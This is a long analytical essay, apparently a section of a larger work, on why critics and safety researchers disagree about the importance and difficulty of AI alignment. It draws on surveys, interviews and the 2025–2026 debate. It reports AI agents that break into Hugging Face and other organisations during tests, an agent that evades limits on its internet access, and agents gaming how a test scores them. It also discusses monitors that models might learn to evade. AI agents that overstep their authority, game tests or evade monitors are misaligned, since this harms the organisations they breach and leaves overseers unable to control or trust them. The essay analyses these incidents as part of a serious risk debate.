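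Critics complain that this reasoning lets pessimists dismiss any good news. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. It argues that their book offers an analogy with evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. Pope similarly says in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* that many arguments people made before there was any real AI to study turned out to be totally wrong.

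The complaint is partly fair. *Some quick thoughts* says its author predicted that people would be able to control systems weaker than themselves, so the good behaviour of current models gives little reason to reconsider. This position is consistent, but it means that almost no good behaviour by a current model could count against the theory. The optimists have a similar problem, because they can treat each fault that a company finds and fixes as proof that the process works. Gyges does offer a test, and would worry more if the technical arguments turned out to be badly wrong for systems near the cutting edge.

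### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. This is strong evidence for critics who trust ordinary engineering, because it suggests that once developers have identified a fault in a present-day model, reducing it may not even need much human labour. The study also gives some support to Belrose and Pope's hope that AI systems will help to control their successors.

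A pessimist would point out that the automated researchers were given a list of failures to target. The most dangerous failure in a later system might be one that nobody had thought to list, or one that the system was hiding. The earlier attempts to stop specification gaming also showed that a failure can be reduced without being eliminated. A failure rate low enough to tolerate in an office assistant may be disastrous in a system that controls something vital.

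In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run and paused much of the work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

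These incidents show that current agents sometimes exceed their authority in the real world, and that laboratories do not always keep them within the limits of a test. They are weaker evidence that agents seek power. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, which makes their behaviour look more like large-scale specification gaming than an attempt to escape human control. Safety researchers can reply that the motive matters less than it seems, because a system that breaks into other people's computers to improve its score is already treating access as a means to an end.

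The optimists can say that the warnings came early, did limited damage and led companies to act. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* describes "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers. In these cases people could switch the systems off, but they did not always notice the problem promptly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July dated back as far as April. A delay of days or months is survivable with current systems, but it might not be with a system that could copy itself widely or disable its monitors.

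OpenAI's next decision, to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, is better evidence on incentives. The release had been planned for October, but Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A critic who trusts commercial pressure can point out that the tests caught the fault before release and that the company gave up a product launch because of it. Safety researchers can reply that OpenAI is one of the best-funded laboratories in the world and had every commercial reason to make its newest model obey instructions, yet had not managed to do so by its own deadline.

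Both readings are reasonable, and they concern different parts of *f*. The failed tests are a reason to think it is harder to train a capable agent to stay within bounds, while the decision to hold the model back is a reason to think a company is less likely to release one that doesn't. But that decision followed a fault the tests were able to detect, in a year when OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. It doesn't show what a company would do if a rival were about to release a similar model, or if its own model had learned to pass the tests.

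## Why do some critics think the problem matters little or can wait?

LeCun, Belrose and Pope expect advanced AI and trust people to manage it. Other critics would give the problem little attention even if nobody had a solution. They have four main reasons, which people often treat as one. Most of these reasons depend on an unstated belief about how hard the problem is.

| Reason | Best-known advocates | What it denies | What it assumes about difficulty |
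|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will never come, or not for a long time | Andrew Ng, Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni | Importance if it never comes, priority if it comes late | The work will not take long once it starts |
| Technology spreads slowly, so the damage will be limited | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Importance | People can contain failures |
| Present harms deserve the attention | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Priority | Nothing |
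| Speculative arguments should carry little weight | David Thorstad | Priority | Warnings will come in time to act on them |

### Is advanced AI too far off?

Andrew Ng has compared fear of evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, so the problem may never arise, which is a claim about how much it matters. Overpopulation also happens slowly enough that settlers would see it coming, which is a claim about difficulty. Someone could think advanced AI is equally distant and still worry that its failures would come too suddenly to fix.

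Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also had more than one reason. He said that current systems were too limited for worry about superintelligence to make sense, and that it was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in jbkjr's *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*. But Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) also quotes him objecting that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". This second objection is a doubt about *f*, since on that view a machine could be extremely intelligent without acting on its own, and even its early arrival would not be alarming.

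In March 2016 Etzioni surveyed Fellows of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research. The AAAI names Fellows for significant contributions, usually made over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent one question to 193 Fellows. The question asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, which it defined, following Nick Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

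| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and on that interpretation 74 of the 80 Fellows saw no reason to worry.

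Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about it in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted him as seeing no danger, although he is one of the best-known people to warn of it.

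Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's book did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Bostrom himself thought the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell argued that if 25 years were too far ahead to matter, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also warned against trusting experts who say "never". In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

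Russell's answer is the best of these points, because it shows that a late date and serious worry can go together. The comparison with climate change is weaker. Today's emissions will do damage for decades, whereas AI that nobody has built does none, so the distant date matters less only if the preparations also take decades. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) had already argued that they would. It predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but said that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If AI is 40 years away, people can wait ten years if the work takes 30, but they are already late if it takes 50. Critics who say AI is too far off to worry about therefore need to estimate how hard the problem is as well as when AI will arrive, unless they think it never will.

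In a November 2016 response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

The evidence on timing has since gone against Etzioni. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave an even chance of machines that can do every task by 2042, which is 26 years after he asked his question. (Superintelligence is a higher bar, so the comparison is loose.) His remark that systems are too limited to worry about has held up even less well. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Success in mathematics is only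 weak evidence that AI can do the messier work of running a company or a laboratory. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an essay they describe in *At a glance* as early evidence from two case studies. Critics can still argue that there are things AI can't yet do, but that claim covers much less than it did in 2016.

### Would slow adoption limit the damage?

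Narayanan and Kapoor do not share Ben's doubt about *a*. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They call AI a normal technology, meaning one like electricity, and stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They claim that a new capability changes the world only after companies have turned it into products and people have reorganised their work around those products, which takes decades.

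Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises what slows progress by saying that developers have to wait for a product to fail in real conditions before they can use the failures to improve it, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

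Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption limits damage relies on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Safety researchers mostly assume that very capable systems will gain power, and try to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop such systems from gaining power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and "least privilege", a security rule that gives each system only the access it needs. They regard AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, though an important one.

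Most of this argument is about containment, although it looks like a claim about the stakes. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report reasoned similarly, and their disagreement also counts as one about difficulty if containment is part of *f*. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control becomes "much more tractable" if AI never greatly outperforms people who use AI themselves. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies may adopt new systems quickly when under pressure from a rival.

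Another weakness is that slow adoption gives no protection from a system that can act without being adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor made nearly the same point about criminals in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The journalist Derek Thompson, who admired their first essay, had asked what would happen if it was wrong. They replied that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The same is true of an agent that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

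Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience against both misuse and misalignment, which means strengthening whatever an attacker or a faulty system might damage. They would help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix flaws in their software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting access to powerful models gains little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They admit that AI could give attackers an advantage for a while and that many of these institutions are poorly defended. Their plan would be expensive, so they don't deny that AI risks deserve effort, but they disagree with safety researchers about where that effort should go.

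The attack on Hugging Face led them to call for more work on controlling AI agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which they published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, argued that known methods would have prevented the attack. But it also said that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control can keep up with capabilities only if people invest in research, usable tools and changes inside companies. In 2025 they had written that staying in control would not require technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They remain cautiously optimistic, but their optimism now depends more explicitly on people making these investments. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. A review in Jotwell took their original essay to imply that new AI safety laws would be premature, but that no longer fits their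 position well.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change, think this whole approach will fail. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will invalidate any calculation of what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI research gradually. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about speed, which affects how hard the problem is as well as how much it matters, because faster change may leave people too little time to find faults. Narayanan nevertheless told Yascha Mounk in 2026, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them.

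### Do present harms deserve the attention?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote a well-known critique of large language models, argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and building biased systems that misjudge people. This argument disputes only the problem's priority, so a person could accept the highest estimates of *a*, *f* and *S* and still think that the next million dollars would do more good if spent on bias. But people often contrast real harms with imaginary ones, and that version of the argument relies on the belief that advanced AI is far off or that arguments about it are too speculative.

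Viktoriya Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, asked what the two kinds of work actually compete for. She considered three resources:

- Media attention. Here she accepted much of the complaint. Most articles on advanced AI had been alarmist and had put researchers off, and she would have been very happy if the media had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether.
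- Funding. Donors who paid for work on advanced AI would probably not have paid for unrelated work on current systems. She described two growing pies that hardly overlapped.
- Talent. The field was too small to drain researchers from anywhere else, and it attracted people with different motives. Someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to work on biased algorithms than on superintelligence.

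She also pointed to problems that matter for both, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model).

Her argument about money works well for donors who have already chosen a cause, but less well for a government or company that divides one budget between causes. Her argument about talent depended on the field being small in 2018. Media attention has gone the opposite way from what she hoped. AI as Normal Technology notes that warnings of existential risk have increasingly reached the wider public.

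The two causes can conflict even when money is plentiful, because they sometimes require opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that keeping powerful models in the hands of a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate wealth and power. Releasing models openly would have the opposite effects. If AI is a normal technology, they write, then inequality, job losses, surveillance and similar harms become far more important than catastrophe. That conclusion depends on their forecast, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects the forecast. Some policies, such as making companies more transparent, help with both sets of risks.

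In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Seth Lazar answers the charge of distraction by arguing that ethicists should study only the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI now. Agents that exceed their authority fall within that limit, and they have also been a present harm since July 2026. That gives people who care only about damage AI has already done a reason to care about containment.

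Many of these critics still reject the way safety researchers describe such events. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues, though it also reports that researchers are increasingly worried. Audrey Watters's talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (November 2026), part of a series on AI in education, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label too. Not all critics who put present harms first accept the reassuring picture of slow, manageable change.

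### Are the arguments too speculative?

David Thorstad's critique of instrumental convergence shows how someone can discount the danger without offering a rival forecast. He distinguishes three claims, and evidence for the weakest does not establish the strongest, which the case for alarm depends on. Someone who keeps finding gaps like this may give arguments for alarm little weight when choosing what to fund.

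Narayanan and Kapoor make the principle more precise by calling a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would hit. More observation would not settle an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade in the same way. Of all the risks they discuss, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative. In a 2024 essay they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

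The distinction matters when information is cheap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind catastrophic misalignment is right, and that ordinary effort would then fail half the time, so *f* is 5%. If a few years of study could show whether the theory is right, it would make sense to fund that study before a much larger programme, which has a 90% chance of being unnecessary. This is a reason to delay the larger programme, but also to give the study high priority.

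Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence comes before the danger. Astronomers knew when the asteroid YR4 would pass, and it could not behave differently while they were watching. Xerxes, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will go on doing so "when it matters". If that is right, even many years of good behaviour would not settle whether an AI is safe. A critic who wants to wait for evidence is therefore assuming that dangerous failures will appear early, which is a belief about how hard the problem is.

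Nate Soares objects that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge's safety, he writes, it would close immediately. A critic can answer that engineers have records of thousands of bridges to work from, and nobody has similar records for AI. But a government that distrusts every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on the problem, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were very small.

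Narayanan and Kapoor's September essay discusses how the incidents of 2026 changed their views on AI safety. Any critic who was waiting for AI agents to break out of a test has now seen it happen. The incidents still don't provide an example of an AI seeking power for its own purposes, which other critics may be waiting for, because the agents in the July attack seem to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

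### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later, according to US congressman Josh Gottheimer's statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

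The signatories warn that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the pace of automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

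The letter contradicts Etzioni's remark that only philosophers, social scientists and writers take the danger seriously. It also challenges the argument from slow adoption, because the signatories fear that AI will change faster than institutions can adapt. But they are a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

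| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Many people who didn't sign may agree with the letter, and some who signed have strong doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and perhaps more harmful than helpful, but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies designed the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. They could all sign because the request was modest. Scott Alexander observed something similar in 2015, when he found that believers and sceptics gave similar advice. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies think preparation deserves priority, but we can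 infer little from it about how hard they think alignment is.

Some sceptics doubt the companies' motives. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* observes that a slowdown would help preserve the leading companies' advantage and spare them expensive research while two of them prepare to go public. But it also warns against dismissing the safety concerns. Others went further and called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this ridiculous, since OpenAI's models hacked one of its partners, the company didn't notice for several days and law enforcement became involved. A financial motive is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it isn't evidence that AI is easy to control.

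The letter also brought some opponents closer together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who had long favoured faster progress, said after the attack that the world might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor have wanted society to harden itself since 2025. By September 2026 they too were writing about how to pace frontier AI, and proposed doing so through standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

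## How far do safety researchers disagree with one another about difficulty?

LeCun and other critics think alignment is manageable. Difficulty would separate them from safety researchers if safety researchers all thought the opposite. But if safety researchers disagree with one another about difficulty as widely as they disagree with the critics, a low estimate of difficulty is not enough to make someone a critic.

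### From trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a well-known chart of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and "P vs NP", to impossible. (P vs NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check.) *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) estimates how much work the middle levels represent.

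| Level | Work counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings | About 3.5 million |
| P vs NP | Attempts so far, without a solution | 3,000–6,000 |

By the same kind of count, people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety. The post estimates that the field is 10–20% of the way to solving the problem, and places alignment's difficulty somewhere between that of the steam engine and Apollo. These estimates are very rough, because most of the figures came from language models and varied considerably for AI safety. The chart also measures more than labour, as its last row shows. Problems past Apollo are harder because they need a new idea that money can't reliably buy.

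Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) covers the same range with three scenarios, all of which the company considered plausible. In the first, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the second, success takes a major scientific effort. In the third, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. The company warned that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, in which case the good behaviour of current models would be poor evidence about which scenario is true.

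Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used Olah's chart to explain his position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He calls most current models "pretty well aligned". If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine and expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could be as hard as Apollo, because developers have yet to meet the hardest parts. People can still check a model's work by reading it, but this will stop being reliable once models are smarter than their overseers. Developers have also done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where money, influence and survival all help a model succeed.

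In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this kind of training would be a catastrophic problem. He also estimated a 5–10% chance that a model would become misaligned just from learning to predict text, but has since lowered that to 1–5% because larger models have shown little sign of it. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought today's systems should have reassured him more, because they show that intelligence "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization".

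A problem that needs only a moderate amount of work can still have a high *f*. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies to Hubinger with the story of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot gave it no brakes, because earlier steam machines had not needed them, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. A superintelligence with a similar flaw might leave nobody to fix it. Some commenters replied that Olah's chart should already account for this danger, while another thought the chart measured working hours. Two researchers could therefore choose the same point on the chart and still disagree about how likely developers are to fail.

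### What safety researchers say when asked

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The first was that the world did too little technical safety research, compared with a world that made a huge effort. The second was that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first and 30% for the second.

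Bensinger published many of the individual answers, with comments.

| Too little research | AI not doing what was intended | What the respondent added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 2% | The chance that people achieve AGI is about 94% |
| 10% | 12% | Developers might ignore what the research tells them to do |
| 25% | 30% | A world willing to make such an effort would also be willing to build AI more slowly |
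| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary, but far from sufficient |
| 98% | 96% | Expects "instant death", even if the people deploying the AI are careless |

The answers to the second question combine *a* and *f*, but the comments help to separate them for the two most extreme respondents. The optimist put the chance of loss at 2% and the chance of AGI at 94%. The pessimist put the chance of loss at 96%, so must have thought AGI at least that likely. The chance of AGI therefore explains almost none of the 48-fold difference between their answers. Unless they had different losses in mind, they disagree almost entirely about difficulty, including whether people could contain a failure. The optimist's 2% is close to Belrose and Pope's 1%.

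The typical safety researcher is more worried than AI researchers in general, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in three AI Impacts surveys. Some of that gap comes from the wording of Bensinger's survey because, as one respondent pointed out, a wonderful future could count as a loss if it might have been far better.

In their comments, respondents also disagreed about what makes the problem difficult. The person who answered 20% and 90% expected even an enormous amount of technical research to remove only about a fifth of the danger, while the one who answered 25% and 30% expected it to remove most of the danger. Other respondents feared that a company would have a solution but apply it badly, or that safe systems would lose out to more capable ones.

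Bensinger had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations answered that question with a probability above 10%. People who gave high probabilities also tended to write more comments, so anyone who judges the field by what researchers write rather than by the probabilities they give may think researchers are more pessimistic than they are.

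Interviews give a similar impression. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight were not necessarily undecided, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacks the most pessimistic part of the field.

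One of the two who rejected the story, Alex Turner, argued that language models have not turned out to be "literal genies" that misread every request. A model asked for a short program that prints a cute message usually writes what the user had in mind. Turner thinks AI could take over only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose, Pope's co-author, was also one of McLean's safety experts. She put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and was more worried that AI would leave wealth and power permanently in the hands of a few. Someone with her view of the difficulty can therefore count as a safety expert in one study and as a critic in the wider debate.

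### The case for expecting success

AI Impacts interviewed several relatively optimistic researchers, including Rohin Shah, who summarised four of the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people motivated by the long-term future. He expected problems to show up in weaker systems first, and the wider field to fix them properly because nobody wants to build a misaligned AI. He also doubted that future systems would have a neat internal objective to pursue at all costs. The systems of the time seemed to him more like a "grab bag" of habits that usually earned a reward.

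This optimism depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI suddenly leapt ahead, Shah would put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was very unsure of that figure. For his overall estimate to stay near 10%, he can give such a leap at most about a 14% chance, since 0.14 × 0.7 is about 0.1. By the same reasoning, a researcher who gave a leap a 50% chance would put the overall chance of doom at 35% or more.

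The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought misaligned AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He described several "saving throws", any one of which would prevent disaster. There might be no real problem, a little effort might be enough to solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. If each had an even chance of working and they were independent, all three would fail only 12.5% of the time. But they may well be connected. If alignment is much harder than it looks, a little effort will fail, and companies may see no need for an agreement until it is too late.

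Christiano started by observing that few dangers can each remove a tenth of the future's expected value, because if many did, hardly any value would be left. Readers objected that this argument bears more on which futures are worth working for than on which are likely. Someone falling from a 90-storey building has almost no hope unless there is a net at the bottom, but that doesn't make a net likely. Christiano's 10% is therefore not quite comparable with Shah's.

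Both men considered the work worth doing. Christiano thought a concerted effort could halve the loss to 5%, largely because so few people were working on the problem. In the formula, his *f* is low and his *r* is high. A third interviewee, Adam Gleave, found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing and saw only about a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as MIRI suggests. He still supported safety research, because some organisations were trying hard to build AGI and the field was paying too little attention to reliability.

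### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks ordinary trial and error will produce solutions that only appear to work. In a 2022 April Fools' Day post, quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". He is therefore pessimistic about both the problem and the people who would have to solve it.

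Later that year Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect failure. Much of it concerns what happens when AI first becomes dangerous. He argues that developers will have tested their methods on weaker systems, but some problems will appear only in systems able to kill people, and developers may get no second chance after a serious mistake with one. Training a system for a goal doesn't guarantee that it adopts that goal, he says, and developers have no reliable signal of whether an answer is aligned. If they train the system using tools that detect bad thoughts, it may only learn to think in ways the tools can't detect. He also expects its abilities to extend to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. Shah sees early warnings as the main reason for hope, but Yudkowsky expects fixes based on those warnings to fail once AI becomes dangerous.

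*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the responses of eight safety researchers at Google DeepMind.

| Yudkowsky's argument | The team's response |
|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Among the most widely accepted |
| Some problems will first appear when AI is already dangerous | Among the most widely accepted, though some expected to create and study safe versions earlier |
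| Abilities will extend further than alignment | Divided |
| The world can't agree not to build AGI | Divided |
| Someone must use AI for one decisive act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system | Mostly rejected |
| There is no plan | Mostly rejected |

The team mostly accepted that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and disagreed more about whether people could avoid building one. They wondered, for example, whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became good at deception, and how much more a safe system would cost.

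The team also found that members often agreed with an argument but not with how much it added to the danger, and wished it had collected a separate score for each. One member mostly agreed that interpretability tools can't make a dangerous AI safe, but thought that catching an existing system planning to kill people would "massively" change the world's response. Counting agreements with Yudkowsky's list therefore makes the team look closer to his conclusion than it is.

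### The argument over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". In a discussion of Bensinger's post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he considered the risk "high, but not extremely high", for example 1–40%. He had put his own estimate at 1–10%. He wanted society to try many helpful measures at once, including ways to slow a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

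He did not dispute that existing safety work might be insufficient. He asked how anyone could be sure enough that it would fail, even with help from advanced AI and extra time gained through careful controls, to conclude that only a global moratorium could make a difference. In the formula, he denied both that *f* is close to 1 and that *r* is close to zero for everything except a ban. One commenter asked in reply how anyone could be confident that this work would be enough.

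Like Shah, MacAskill thought that much depended on how fast AI progressed. His best guess was that once AI fully automated AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one year. Others expected ten years' worth or more, and he thought this might explain much of the difference in their optimism.

Even people who study AI risk for a living can badly misread each other's use of "important". Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was fairly relaxed about AI. He later explained that "enormously important" could have been a polite way to describe a danger with a 1 in 10,000 chance, which would still be among the most serious society faces. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, thought the review was clear and that MacAskill found the situation frightening.

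By the end of the discussion, Bensinger thought MacAskill agreed with MIRI on most of what it cared about, including that a slowdown might be needed and that companies were being irresponsible. He considered this agreement far more significant than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris replied that the book had emphasized near-certain death, so reviewers were right to respond to that claim.

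### Who becomes a safety researcher?

Safety researchers seem to agree much more about how much the problem matters than about how hard it is. But people who think advanced AI is a fantasy seldom make a career of aligning it, so the field would mostly agree on importance whatever its critics believed. That agreement therefore doesn't show that importance is what divides researchers from critics. McLean acknowledges this selection bias, since everyone approached for the interviews already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

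The same process should also filter out people who think alignment is easy. Suppose people join the field if they put the expected loss above 0.01*S*. Ana, who trusts ordinary testing, and Ben, who thinks advanced AI is unlikely, both put it at 0.018*S*, so they would both join, and the field would disagree about difficulty and about whether advanced AI will arrive. If the threshold were 0.1*S*, neither would join, and the field would agree on both questions. A simple rule like this can't explain a field that agrees on one question and disagrees on the other.

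The timing of the work may explain the difference. Someone who thinks advanced AI is centuries away can leave the problem to later researchers. The economist Robin Hanson, whom AI Impacts also interviewed, reasoned this way. He thought perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem now, and that most other effort would be wasted until there were concrete designs to work on. Someone who expects advanced AI soon can't wait, even if they think alignment will probably succeed. Doubts about *a* should therefore keep more people out of the field than doubts about *f*. Shah agreed with almost everything Hanson said, but noted that it was "(kind of) arguing that I shouldn't be doing AI safety research at all".

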